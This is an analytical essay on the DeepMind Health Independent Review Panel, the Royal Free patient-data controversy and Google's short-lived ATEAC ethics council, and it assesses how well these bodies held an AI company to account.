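# The DeepMind Health review panel as a model for holding AI companies to account

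## How DeepMind set up a panel to review its health work, 2016–2018

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel was a group of nine outsiders who examined the work that DeepMind, a British artificial intelligence company, did with Britain's National Health Service (NHS). DeepMind chose them, paid their costs and let them publish what they found. The panel began in 2016, issued two annual reports and ended after DeepMind announced in November 2018 that its health work would move to Google. When they started, its members knew of no other company that had let outsiders examine its work on the same terms, which is why people still cite the panel in debates about how to hold AI companies to account.

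Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and Alphabet now owns both companies. In February 2016 DeepMind launched a health division, DeepMind Health, led by Suleyman. Its main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital staff to signs of acute kidney injury. This is sudden kidney damage that causes few symptoms at first, and doctors detect it mainly through a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The NHS already had a standard formula for spotting that rise in test results. Streams showed the resulting alerts next to the patient's earlier results. It did not use AI, though DeepMind said later versions might.

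### The Royal Free records

The project began in July 2015, when clinicians at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, one of the largest healthcare providers in the NHS, approached DeepMind. On 29 September, the trust signed an information sharing agreement with Google UK. According to medConfidential (2016), a group that campaigns for medical privacy, the person who signed for Google was DeepMind's "cofounder and head of applied AI", which was Suleyman's post.

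DeepMind then received identifiable records of 1.6 million patients so that it could test Streams. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), in its first annual report, placed the transfer between October and November 2015. Powles and Hodson (2017) give the fullest account, in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, and date the first flow of data to 18 November. Hodson had broken the story as a journalist at *New Scientist*, so the article is not neutral, but it documents its claims closely. The data included every blood test at the trust over the previous five years, records of admissions and discharges, and diagnoses, some of which, such as broken bones, had no bearing on kidney injury.

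Nobody asked the patients or told them. The trust and DeepMind relied on the principle of direct care, which lets staff who are treating a patient share that patient's record without asking each time. They applied it to everyone in the dataset, arguing that any patient might one day develop kidney injury. Powles and Hodson thought the principle did not extend that far, since most of these people would never need care for their kidneys and some had left the hospital for good or died. They also found that DeepMind and the trust had consulted neither the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, nor the bodies that oversee health research and medical devices. The only outside check came in December, after the data had moved, when NHS officials looked over a self-assessment of computer security.

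Data protection law separates the data controller, which decides how to use personal data, from the data processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. The 2015 agreement made the Royal Free the controller and DeepMind the processor. Powles and Hodson argued that DeepMind had so much discretion over the data that it was arguably a joint controller despite the agreement. Most of the legal duties fall on the controller, so when the ICO ruled in July 2017 that the transfer had broken the law, it ruled against the hospital trust. The panel was one of the few other places where people could seek an explanation of DeepMind's own conduct.

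### What it takes to hold someone to account

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is much narrower than the everyday use of the word for almost anything good an institution does. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but his definition isn't limited to government.

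Two details of Bovens's account matter for a panel like DeepMind's. An actor can take on the duty to explain itself voluntarily, and the consequences can be informal or imposed by someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish anyone but can expose a failure that a parliament or the press then acts on. Bovens did insist that consequences be possible, because otherwise an organisation is only providing information.

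Bovens also argued that publishing documents is not accountability, because no particular body has to scrutinise them. He excluded consultation too, because the people consulted give their views before a decision and nobody has to justify anything to them afterwards. He wrote that judgement and sanctions were often missing from the panels through which public agencies report to citizens, and he left open how many of those panels counted as accountability.

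By mid-2017 several outside bodies with different roles advised or scrutinised DeepMind Health. Four senior figures in medicine and health policy met regularly as the Health Advisory Board to advise and challenge the company. In a security audit, First Base Technologies tested the app and the data centre for weaknesses and graded what it found, which is a narrower job than judging a company's conduct. The ICO, as regulator, had statutory powers that DeepMind could not opt out of. The review panel chose its own questions, looked into what the company had done and published its opinion, but it had no legal powers and saw only what DeepMind agreed to show it.

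### Which came first, the panel or the criticism

DeepMind has always maintained that it set up the panel unprompted. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that the company invited its nine reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". The company's formal reply to the first annual report, DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), gives the date as February 2016, and King (2018) repeated that date in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*.

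Other sources give the opposite account. Research Professional News reported that DeepMind set up the panel in response to concerns about the Royal Free data. The Science Media Centre's *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel* dates the invitations to June 2016 and describes them as a response to criticism. If that date were right, the panel would look like damage control, because *New Scientist* had already revealed the scale of the data transfer on 29 April.

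The panel existed, with members, before the scandal. Business Insider India's *A startup owned by Google is about to be scrutinised* (2016), published on 27 April, two days before the *New Scientist* story, reported that DeepMind had set up a board of nine reviewers when it launched the health unit in February. It named three of them and added that the board had not yet held an official meeting. BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) gives the same order of events. The June date may mark the first formal meeting, though that is a guess. Suleyman's own remarks could have added to the confusion. In a BBC report summarised by the privacy association IAPP, he talked about setting up the nine reviewers while also saying that he understood the public's surprise at the company's work.

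DeepMind's account gets the order of events right but describes the rest too favourably. "Long before" was about nine weeks. The launch announcement (DeepMind, 2016), as it now appears on the company's website, promises that clinicians and patients would lead on "oversight and governance" but does not mention a panel. By the launch, the agreement with the Royal Free was five months old and the records had already been transferred, so the reviewers could only question the transfer afterwards.

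### The first rules

Suleyman picked all nine members himself. They were Mike Bracken, formerly the government's chief digital officer; Martin Bromiley; Elisabeth Buggins; Eileen Burbidge, a technology investor; Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*; Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament; Donal O'Donoghue; Matthew Taylor; and John Tooke, a professor of medicine. Suleyman wrote that he had not known any of them beforehand and that he wanted people who would "yell at us". The members made a slightly weaker claim, that none had worked with him and many had not met him.

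This rule weakened the panel's judgement more than any other, however good its members were, because it let the head of the division under review choose the reviewers. It also left the panel without a specialist in data protection, the subject that had got DeepMind into trouble, as Jon Baines, who chaired the National Association of Data Protection Officers, pointed out to Quartz in July 2017.

Once appointed, the members elected Huppert as chair, declared their outside interests, and set their own agenda and timetable. DeepMind required only that they publish a report every year. They took no pay, as a sign of independence.

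Panel members also did not sign a non-disclosure agreement, the contract companies normally use to stop outsiders from revealing what they have learned. They signed a short pledge instead, though Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers "took a little more convincing". Members could talk to the press whenever they liked. The panel's claim to hold DeepMind to account depended heavily on this freedom, because it could not fine DeepMind or halt a project. The only consequences DeepMind faced were bad publicity and whatever hospitals, regulators or politicians might do after reading a bad report, and secrecy would have removed both.

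The panel had fairly strong formal powers to ask questions. Huppert described its access as "almost unfettered", and its members read DeepMind's contracts with the Royal Free without the redactions in the public versions. When the Royal Free and DeepMind replaced their original agreement in November 2016, the trust announced that the reviewers could inspect the logs of every access to patient data. According to a press briefing on the new agreement, *Key Q&A for media*, they could also inspect the software that processed the data. However, the panel's remit did not cover the Royal Free's own conduct, and the panel did not discuss the transfer with the trust.

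It is less clear how much use the reviewers made of their access. At the launch of the first report, Burbidge told journalists that Streams used a "different kind" of AI, and DeepMind had to explain afterwards that it used none. Quartz also asked whether the panel had talked to DeepMind about how its plans for the Royal Free had changed over time, and it had not. Rules about access could not make up for the fact that the reviewers were busy people doing unpaid work in a field most of them did not know well.

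DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year for a secretariat, travel and outside help, and the panel could hire anyone it wished without asking for approval. The panel invited three firms to bid for the security tests and picked one. It also commissioned a legal opinion from the law firm Mills & Reeve, and asked the royal colleges, the professional bodies for doctors, to recommend the best people to assess each medical project. In its first year the panel spent £59,315, almost a fifth over budget. DeepMind agreed to pay the difference and promised more money if the panel needed it, but a much bigger investigation would still have needed the company's consent.

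DeepMind's duty to explain itself was the weakest part of the arrangement. The company had volunteered for scrutiny and published replies to the panel's recommendations, but no law obliged it to continue. The panel strengthened the duty slightly in its second year by drawing up 12 principles for health technology companies, on matters such as privacy, profit and competition (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018). DeepMind agreed that the panel would judge it against these principles, and the panel planned to ask for a self-assessment on each one every year.

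### Pay, notice and the choice of new members

After a year the members had decided that working for nothing could not last. Huppert said at the launch that for some of them it was "unsustainable", and the burden was worst for those without an employer willing to donate their time. In 2017 the panel considered four ways forward:

- DeepMind could pay each member an honorarium in return for a set amount of time, much as the government pays board members of its arm's-length bodies. The panel thought this should go with fixed terms and a more independent way of choosing members.
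- Someone else could pay, perhaps a foundation with an interest in openness in business. That would be more independent, but people might ask why a third party should want to save DeepMind money.
- DeepMind could give an agreed sum to charity for each member's work. This would weaken the financial incentive, but only people who could afford to work unpaid would be able to join.
- The members could stay unpaid, and accept that it would be harder to recruit people and to get enough of their time.

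They preferred the first, with the option of passing the money to a charity or another organisation. DeepMind Health agreed to pay each member £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director of an NHS body. For nine people that comes to £55,413, more than the panel's nominal budget. Members had to attend at least three of the four meetings a year. The panel also proposed a supplement for the chair.

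Paying members gave them more time to ask questions but made their judgement look somewhat less independent. The panel had foreseen this and had tied the honorarium to more independent appointments. Members were paid, but appointments did not become much more independent. Under the rules that the panel reported in 2018, its chair and a representative of DeepMind would nominate new members together, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. This was an improvement on 2016, when Suleyman had chosen everyone alone, but it still gave a veto to the holder of the post whose title appears on the 2015 agreement with the Royal Free. The panel had also asked for staggered three-year terms, which DeepMind had accepted in 2017, but under the 2018 rules members were appointed for one year, with a suggested length of up to three.

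At DeepMind's request, the panel also agreed to give the company at least five working days' notice of anything the reviewers meant to publish about their work outside the annual report, and a chance to respond. DeepMind could not block publication, and letting the subject of a criticism reply is ordinary fairness. But a year earlier the members had said they were free to speak to the press "however and whenever we wish", and now a reviewer who found something urgent would have to wait a week before publishing it.

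The same report announced that three new reviewers would replace Bracken, Bromiley and Horton: David Lock, a senior barrister; Maxine Mackintosh of OneHealthTech; and Jeremy Taylor of National Voices. Huppert was also stepping down as chair, because the panel had limited its chairs to two years in a row.

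## What the panel found, what it changed and how it ended, 2017–2019

The panel relied heavily on experts it hired. For its first annual report, in July 2017, it commissioned a legal opinion, a test of DeepMind's computer security, specialist reviews of three medical projects and a study of how easily hospital staff could use Streams.

### The findings of July 2017

The security results were good. Analysts from First Base Technologies spent two weeks on the app, the data centre and the way DeepMind wrote its software. They found 11 weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium severity. Two were in the app and eight in the interface it uses to exchange data with other systems. The medium-severity weakness was that any user on the network could, in principle, alter certain files on some servers. DeepMind Health replied that a user would first have to log in to the server and that it controlled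 those logins tightly, but it promised to reduce the number of such files.

First Base examined only systems that DeepMind controlled, so its results don't cover the Royal Free's systems. Security tests also couldn't settle the complaint about Streams, which was that DeepMind should not have had most of the records.

The medical specialists liked all three projects: Streams, research on reading eye scans, and research on planning radiotherapy. But they thought DeepMind had not always appreciated how hard it is to introduce something new into a hospital, and nobody had yet fully assessed any of the projects in everyday use. Hu-Tech, a consultancy that studies how people use equipment, found smaller problems that matter on a ward. For example, clinicians could not work the screen in surgical gloves, and the app needed to warn them when it lost its signal.

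Peter Wainman of Mills & Reeve wrote the legal opinion. The panel asked him whether DeepMind had acted as a data controller or a data processor, and whether it had broken the Data Protection Act, breached patients' confidence or redacted too much of its published contracts. According to the panel, Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a processor, and found no evidence that it had broken its agreements with the Royal Free or breached confidence. That left the hospital, as controller, to answer for any breach of data protection law, and the panel said it would not comment further. The panel published only a summary of his opinion, although it included the other experts' reports in its appendices.

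The panel's biggest mistake was failing to judge whether DeepMind had behaved well in taking the records. That was the panel's job, and regulators were already working out who was legally liable. People can reasonably criticise a data processor for accepting five years of records on 1.6 million people to test an app for kidney injury. The reviewers had seen the letters between the hospital, DeepMind and the regulators, yet the only formal concern they raised in that part of the report was that the 2015 agreement had been unclear, which they said had since changed. They had a decent reason for caution, since they did not want to prejudice an investigation that was still open when they wrote, and they promised to return to the matter once it closed.

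### The Information Commissioner's ruling

The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, ruled on 3 July 2017, just before the panel published. She said in the press notice of the ruling, the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), that patients would not reasonably have expected the hospital to use their records in this way, and that it should have been far more open with them. The campaign group medConfidential, which had first complained to the ICO in June 2016, counted breaches of four of the Data Protection Act's principles in its *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017).

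Denham asked the Royal Free to sign an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the project and for future trials, set out how it would respect patients' confidence, complete an assessment of the effects on privacy, and commission an audit that she could publish. She did not fine the hospital, though she had the power to impose fines of up to £500,000. In A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, two of the law firm's data protection specialists doubted that the case met the legal test for a fine, which required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress. The hospital kept using Streams while it made the changes. The outcome was mild, and an undertaking is voluntary in form, but the Commissioner could also prosecute and fine, powers the panel did not have.

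The ruling spared DeepMind because the law then held only the controller liable for a breach, as ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* pointed out. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, extended liability to processors. On the day the ruling appeared, Suleyman and King cited it as recognition that DeepMind had acted on the hospital's instructions throughout.

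Powles and Hodson (2018) disputed this in *Response to DeepMind*, their reply to a rebuttal that DeepMind's staff and advisers had sent the journal. The rebuttal listed 47 points of disagreement with their earlier article. They argued that the Commissioner had never established who decided how to use the data, and that she had accepted DeepMind's description of itself as fact without offering evidence for it. Yet the National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the confidentiality of health records, had noticed that parts of the contract looked like an agreement between two controllers.

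Denham's letter to the hospital did state that the relationship was that of controller to processor, and A&O Shearman took that as settling the matter. Its lawyers called DeepMind's involvement largely a red herring, because the hospital would have broken most of the same rules if it had built and tested the app itself. This is a good argument about the hospital's duties, but it doesn't show that DeepMind had no say in what the data were for. The sentences the lawyers quoted from Denham give a conclusion without reasons. When the panel returned to the subject in 2018, it noted that the Commissioner had agreed with its own legal opinion. If Powles and Hodson were right about how Denham reached her conclusion, her agreement added little support to that opinion.

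The audit that Denham had required produced a similar disagreement. The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust announced in *Royal Free London publishes audit Streams app* that the law firm Linklaters had found the trust's use of Streams lawful. The panel noted that this, too, matched its own advice. Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, thought Linklaters had applied the wrong test. She had already rejected the direct-care argument in a letter (National Data Guardian, 2016) because clinicians had not yet used the app to provide direct care.

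In *Common law duty of confidentiality*, Denham (2018) asked Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, for her opinion of the audit. Linklaters had argued that a hospital breaches confidence only if the disclosure would trouble a reasonable clinician's conscience. Caldicott replied that the test should be what a patient would reasonably expect (National Data Guardian, 2018). She also questioned whether it was proportionate to use so many patients' records for a system that would benefit so few of them. She published the exchange in August 2019 in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use*, a month after the ICO had closed the case with no outstanding concerns.

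Caldicott acknowledged that she had no power to rule on the common law of confidence. She still gave her view of how the hospital had treated its patients, so the panel's lack of legal power can't explain why it held back from judging DeepMind.

### What changed, and who caused it

The most important reform came in November 2016, eight months before the panel's first report, when the Royal Free and DeepMind replaced their contract. According to the panel's own history of the project, the new contract followed criticism in *New Scientist* and other media. Powis (2016), the hospital's medical director, sent Caldicott the new agreements that month, along with a leaflet for patients and a privacy impact assessment. The press deserves most of the credit for the new contract, and the regulators' inquiries probably helped.

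The panel's influence on the publication of contracts is harder to judge, because it helped make publication a commitment but did not start the practice. In 2017 it recommended that DeepMind publish all its future contracts with public bodies, with few or no redactions. DeepMind had already published three, and Suleyman and King said this corrected their mistake of not publicising the 2015 work. The company later published its contract with Yeovil District Hospital, and King promised in June 2018 to keep the agreements public.

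The panel's clearest effects were small changes to the app. After Hu-Tech's review, DeepMind developed a warning for lost signal and improved how staff could filter patient lists. It also replaced a yes-or-no button, which the panel's experts thought ambiguous, with three choices. Probably no one else would have asked for these changes, since journalists and the ICO were interested in the data.

The panel was too generous about security. It wrote in 2018 that DeepMind had dealt with the weaknesses First Base found, and that the panel saw no need for another test that year. But the company's update, which the panel printed on the same page, described several of the fixes as planned and one as blocked until outside software changed. In July 2017 DeepMind had also promised to launch, by the end of the year, the first steps of Verifiable Data Audit, an unalterable log of every access to patient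 data. In June 2018 it still described the system as under development.

The panel saw the greatest improvement in DeepMind's work with patients and the public. By 2018 the company had an online group of more than 50 patients and carers, and a day-long meeting in January had helped it draft a set of values. Simon Denegri, an expert on involving patients in medical research whom the panel hired in both years, thought DeepMind was a leader in its field. The panel had pressed for this improvement and deserves some of the credit, though DeepMind had begun the work in September 2016 with Rosamund Snow, the patient editor of the medical journal *The BMJ*. But the company still had no coherent plan for following up its priorities, and it paid members of the group in shopping vouchers, which the reviewers thought was hardest on the poorest.

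Some recommendations led to no change. The panel had worried in 2017 that managers or lawyers might use the time-stamped records in Streams against doctors and nurses, and that hospitals might avoid the app for that reason. DeepMind replied that it had not designed Streams for performance management, but it confirmed the panel's worry by saying it could supply the records if a legal case required them.

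The panel also failed to get a proper explanation of DeepMind's relationship with Google. In 2017 it complained that the company was doing too little to address the public's fear that patient data would end up with Google, and DeepMind agreed to make public engagement a priority. A year later the panel found the explanation still "conspicuous by its absence".

### The questions of June 2018

The 12 principles in the second report went beyond legal requirements. The reviewers did not want to spend all their time reacting to events, and they hoped other health technology companies would adopt the principles too.

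| Principle | What the company should do |
| --- | --- |
| Benefit to data providers | See that patients and health systems gain from what it learns from their data |
| Engagement | Consult patients, carers, practitioners and the public, and respond to them |
| Design for safety and utility | Make it easier for staff to do the right thing |
| Evidence | Produce and share evidence that its products work, and not exaggerate |
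| Anti-monopoly | Promote competition and make its systems work with those of others |
| Model employer | Offer equal pay, a living wage and flexible working, and promote diversity |
| Legal and ethical | Obey the letter and spirit of the law, including on tax |
| Privacy | Protect patients' privacy in the design and use of its products |
| Security | Keep all its data at the highest level of security |
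| Transparency | Be open about its work and contracts, within the limits of privacy |
| Reasonable profit | Avoid excessive profit from the public sector and, where possible, open its accounts on each contract |
| Openness | Let any member of staff raise concerns without fear |

DeepMind assessed itself against each principle, and the panel printed the answers without grading them. In some answers, DeepMind avoided the hard part of the principle. It did not mention tax in its answer on obeying the law. On profit, it promised to charge hospitals a fair fee and, where possible, to tie payment to results, but it did not address open accounts. A second round might have exposed these omissions, but the panel closed before it could hold one.

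The reviewers also could not find out how DeepMind Health meant to make money, even after detailed conversations with the company. TechCrunch reported that hospitals were getting Streams essentially free for the first five years. The reviewers saw no plan to sell patient data or use it for advertising, and the contracts restricted what DeepMind could do with the data. They could only guess that the company hoped to earn money in other countries, or to build up the DeepMind brand and sell more of Google's cloud storage, or that Alphabet intended the project as charity. They warned that a supplier in this position could lock hospitals in and become a monopoly, but were encouraged that Streams used an open standard for exchanging data. King answered that the company was still developing its business model and would share its ideas when they were further ahead.

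The report was most far-sighted about the commitments DeepMind had made without any law or contract requiring them, which were much of what the panel was there to monitor. The reviewers asked what would happen to these commitments if DeepMind Health's managers left, or if Alphabet told the company to break them. They recommended that DeepMind look for ways to make its public commitments reliable in either case, and specify which data could ever pass to other parts of Alphabet.

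One of DeepMind's commitments was already causing confusion. DeepMind stated on its website that "data will never be connected to Google accounts or services", but its breast screening research was going to use a Google cloud service. The panel thought Google's cloud was secure and did not object to its use, but it wanted DeepMind to explain in simple language what "connected" meant.

Two months earlier, Powles and Hodson had suggested writing the pledge about Google into every contract as a legal guarantee, which would have let a hospital enforce it. King responded to the panel by stressing that DeepMind's contracts already bound it to use patient data only on the hospitals' instructions. His reply offered no protection for promises that were not in the contracts.

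### The move to Google

On 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. Five months earlier, the panel had asked what would happen if DeepMind's owner changed its plans. Digital Health's *DeepMind's Streams technology to join tech giant Google* (2018) reported that the team would stay in London under King, with help from David Feinberg, who was due to take over Google's health strategy in January. DeepMind would continue its medical research. Its founders wrote that they wanted Streams to become an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere, and that joining Google would help it spread faster.

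TechCrunch asked whether outside reviewers would continue to oversee Streams. A spokesperson answered that the panel had been "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and was unlikely to suit the app now that it was becoming part of a global effort. This is a poor reason for ending outside review. The hospitals using Streams were still British at the time, the panel had written its principles to apply worldwide, and Google could have appointed reviewers from other countries if British ones were not enough.

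Critics were more concerned about the data. Powles, quoted in Computer Weekly, called the announcement "trust demolition", because DeepMind had repeatedly promised never to connect people's identifiable health data to Google. In Gizmodo's *Privacy Advocates Raise Alarm Over Google's Takeover*, Carissa Véliz, who studies digital ethics at Oxford, argued that the public had only the company's word that DeepMind was independent of Alphabet, and that this was no longer enough. MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears* said more mildly that DeepMind seemed to be weakening its commitment. The founders had written in their announcement that patient data remained under the hospitals' strict control and that the hospitals would make every decision about its use. Computer Weekly reported that King, answering the critics on Twitter, accepted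 that the public was right to be concerned about patient data but insisted that this data was not DeepMind's.

Both statements were about who controlled the data, but the critics were asking whether DeepMind had kept its promise. The pledge covered Google's services as well as its accounts, and Streams was about to become a Google service, so the critics were right on the ordinary meaning of the words. DeepMind could perhaps have argued that "connected" meant something narrower, such as combining hospital records with what Google knew about the same person. But the panel had asked it to clarify this in June, and King's reply to the panel's report had not done so.

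In April 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* published an account of the panel's last months, which the *Toronto Star* reprinted. It described disputes over how much information the reviewers could see, whether their recommendations should bind the company, and how independent DeepMind was of Google, and reported that some members felt blindsided. Only the dispute about Google is easy to recognise in the panel's annual reports, which otherwise praise the company's openness and describe the reviewers' access as broad. If the newspaper was right, the members left serious disagreements about their own powers out of their reports, even though they were free to publish them.

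The hospitals had more influence over the move than the reviewers did, because each hospital had its own contract and could decide whether to transfer it. The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust signed new agreements with Google Health UK in September 2019, ten months after the announcement. According to ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* (2018, later updated), Yeovil was the only one of six hospital partners to decline. Yeovil told the BBC it did not need Streams at the time.

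## Two other bodies compared: DeepMind Ethics & Society and Google's 2019 advisory council

While the panel was at work, DeepMind and Google set up two other bodies with outside members. In October 2017, three months after the panel's first report, DeepMind launched DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit advised by outside fellows. In March 2019, four months after DeepMind announced that Streams would move, Google appointed an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) and abolished it nine days later. The three bodies had very different jobs, though people often mention them together as attempts at AI ethics by the same corporate group.

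### A research unit with outside advisers

Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* that the unit had two aims. It would show people who build technology how to apply ethics in their work, and it would help the public foresee what AI might do and steer it so that everyone benefits. The unit was run by Legassick, a technology consultant, and Harding, who had managed policy for Google and advised the British government. According to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*, it started with eight full-time researchers, six fellows and partnerships with nine research institutions, and DeepMind planned to have 25 staff within a year.

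The New York Post's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017) named the six fellows: the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (whom it called a physicist), the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, the computer scientist Edward Felten, the climate diplomat Christiana Figueres, and James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey. Like the panel's first members, they were unpaid and signed no non-disclosure agreements, as Telecompaper's *Google's DeepMind starts new, open, ethics unit* (2017) reported.

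DeepMind said the fellows would provide "oversight, critical feedback and guidance" on the unit's own research strategy and programme of work. A fellow who thought the unit was studying the wrong questions could tell DeepMind or a newspaper. But nothing DeepMind announced entitled the fellows to inspect a product, read a contract or stop a project, and Quartz saw no sign that the unit would examine DeepMind's own work. The fellows therefore had less to speak about than the panel did, which made their freedom to speak less useful.

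The unit's five principles, which the fellows, other academics and civil society groups helped to write, had the same limit. They committed the unit to research that was socially beneficial, rigorous, open about its funding, drawn from many disciplines, and attentive to the public's views. These are sensible rules for a research institute, but a researcher could follow all of them while another part of the company mishandled hospital records. The panel's 12 principles, by contrast, covered how DeepMind Health treated patients, competitors and the taxpayer.

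The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that studies ethical questions in biology and medicine, made a related criticism within days of the launch. In *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence*, a post that its website now dates to 2023, the Council predicted that the unit would be an important source of knowledge but would lack the independence needed to build public confidence, because it sat inside DeepMind. This is correct, but it matters mostly for people who mistook the unit for a watchdog, since DeepMind had called it a research unit from the start.

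TechCentral.ie, in *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017), expected the launch of DeepMind Ethics & Society to help repair the company's image after the Information Commissioner's ruling that July. The unit can't have begun as a response to the ruling, since Telecompaper reported that it had been in development for 18 months. Work on it therefore began in about April 2016, the month *New Scientist* revealed the scale of the Royal Free transfer, so the bad publicity may still have played a part.

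The unit hosted a discussion at the WIRED Festival, where Joy Buolamwini, a researcher known for her work on bias in face recognition, gave the keynote, according to MIT Media Lab's *Poet of Code @ WIRED Festival UK*. DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world* lists support for public discussions and citizens' juries run with the Royal Society and the RSA, a British charity, as well as unrestricted grants to several universities. The same page describes the unit's ethicists as working closely with DeepMind's AI researchers to find ways of reducing risk. This work may have changed some projects, but outsiders would have no way to know.

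DeepMind seems never to have announced the unit's end. An undated Social Science Research Council profile of the researcher William Isaac still places him on its "Ethics and Society Team". The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of public-interest technology projects, now lists the unit as "put to rest". Ethics research continued at the company. In a presentation, Google DeepMind (2024) cited papers on the risks of language models and on the ethics of AI assistants. It also described an AGI Safety Council, led by the DeepMind founder Shane Legg, which works to protect the company's research against extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

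One of the fellows, Manyika, has since become a senior vice-president at Google and its president for research, labs, technology and society, according to the author notes in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). His appointment is not evidence that he was a soft critic in 2017, but a company that picks its own advisers will tend to pick people it might also want to hire.

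### The ethics board promised in 2014

Ethics & Society was separate from an older and much more secretive ethics board. Google agreed to establish that board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, according to sources who spoke to the technology news site The Information. The writer Sebastian Mallaby, interviewed in Executive Functions' *The many challenges of AI safety*, described the board as a condition of the sale. It was supposed to be separate from Google's corporate leadership, and Google was also supposed to keep DeepMind's AI out of military use.

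On paper, this board had far more power than the review panel. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* summarised a 2019 article in the magazine *1843*, whose source said the two companies had signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that gave the board sole control of any AGI DeepMind created. Suleyman said in 2017 that the board was concerned with AGI, which he thought was 10 to 30 years away, so it would have done little to oversee a kidney app.

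The public could not check any of this. The Guardian reported that DeepMind had "consistently refused" to name the board's members, describe its discussions or confirm that it had ever met. The *1843* article reported a rumour that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on it. If they did, the board gave DeepMind some protection from Google but did not provide outside scrutiny of DeepMind. Mallaby also said that between 2016 and 2019 Hassabis campaigned secretly, under the name Project Mario, to get Google's leadership to grant an independent safety board, which suggests that the 2014 promise had not produced one.

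### The nine days of ATEAC

Google's council grew out of another dispute. In 2018 Google's employees had rebelled against a military contract, and the company retreated from it and published a set of AI Principles. ATEAC was meant to help Google apply them. In Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), the company named eight members, who would meet four times in 2019, starting in April:

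- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy at Carnegie Mellon University
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences
- Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath
- William Burns, a former American diplomat
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford
- Dyan Gibbens, the head of the drone company Trumbull
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank
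- De Kai, a computer scientist in Hong Kong

Google wanted the council's views on problems such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) also lists the use of AI by authoritarian states and whether to do military work. Google said it planned to publish a report summarising the discussions, and it encouraged members to share general lessons in their own work. But the report would have been Google's, and the company did not promise to respond to the council's advice.

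Google announced the council on 26 March. Acquisti soon withdrew, saying on Twitter that it was not "the right forum for me" to do this work. Gizmodo Australia thought it unclear whether the reaction to James had influenced him. On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter demanding that Google remove James. Business Insider counted more than 500 staff signatures at one point. Gizmodo's *Google gives up on AI ethics board* put the total at around 2,500 when the council ended. Common Dreams (2019), quoting Vox, reported that Gibbens's appointment also drew objections because it reopened the argument inside Google about military AI.

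On 4 April, Google added a note to the top of its original announcement of the council, which had never met. The company wrote that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted" and that it was "going back to the drawing board".

### Whether Google should have ended it

The protesters' letter, which Gizmodo Australia printed in full, made two main arguments, the first about James herself. The protesters called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and wrote that by appointing her, Google endorsed her views and treated them as worthy of a place in its decisions. Someone at Google had defended the choice as "diversity of thought", which the protesters called a weaponisation of the language of diversity.

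Second, they argued that the harms of AI fall unevenly, so people from the groups most at risk should be at the centre of decisions. Their examples included systems that do not recognise trans people or "hear" higher voices, and tools that help the police with surveillance. Buolamwini, who had spoken at DeepMind's event, was among the academics and campaigners who signed in support.

Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, made the case for the council. Google had drafted a policy on face recognition, and the members were going to spend a day of their first meeting, at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them, looking for its faults. Bryson wanted to ask whether the policy also covered other ways computers can learn about people, such as from their posture, their laughter or how they use a pen on a tablet. She argued that laws on these things come slowly,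 so companies' internal policies are part of the public's defence in the meantime. She concluded that without the meeting everyone would be less safe, including the disadvantaged groups in whose name people had attacked the council.

She also thought the protesters had misunderstood the council, which was "not an ethics board" and was never meant to control the company. Google had told her it wanted people who knew things its staff did not, who differed from one another, and who would speak bluntly but also listen and change their minds. On that view, the council was partly meant to include people most Google employees would never hire.

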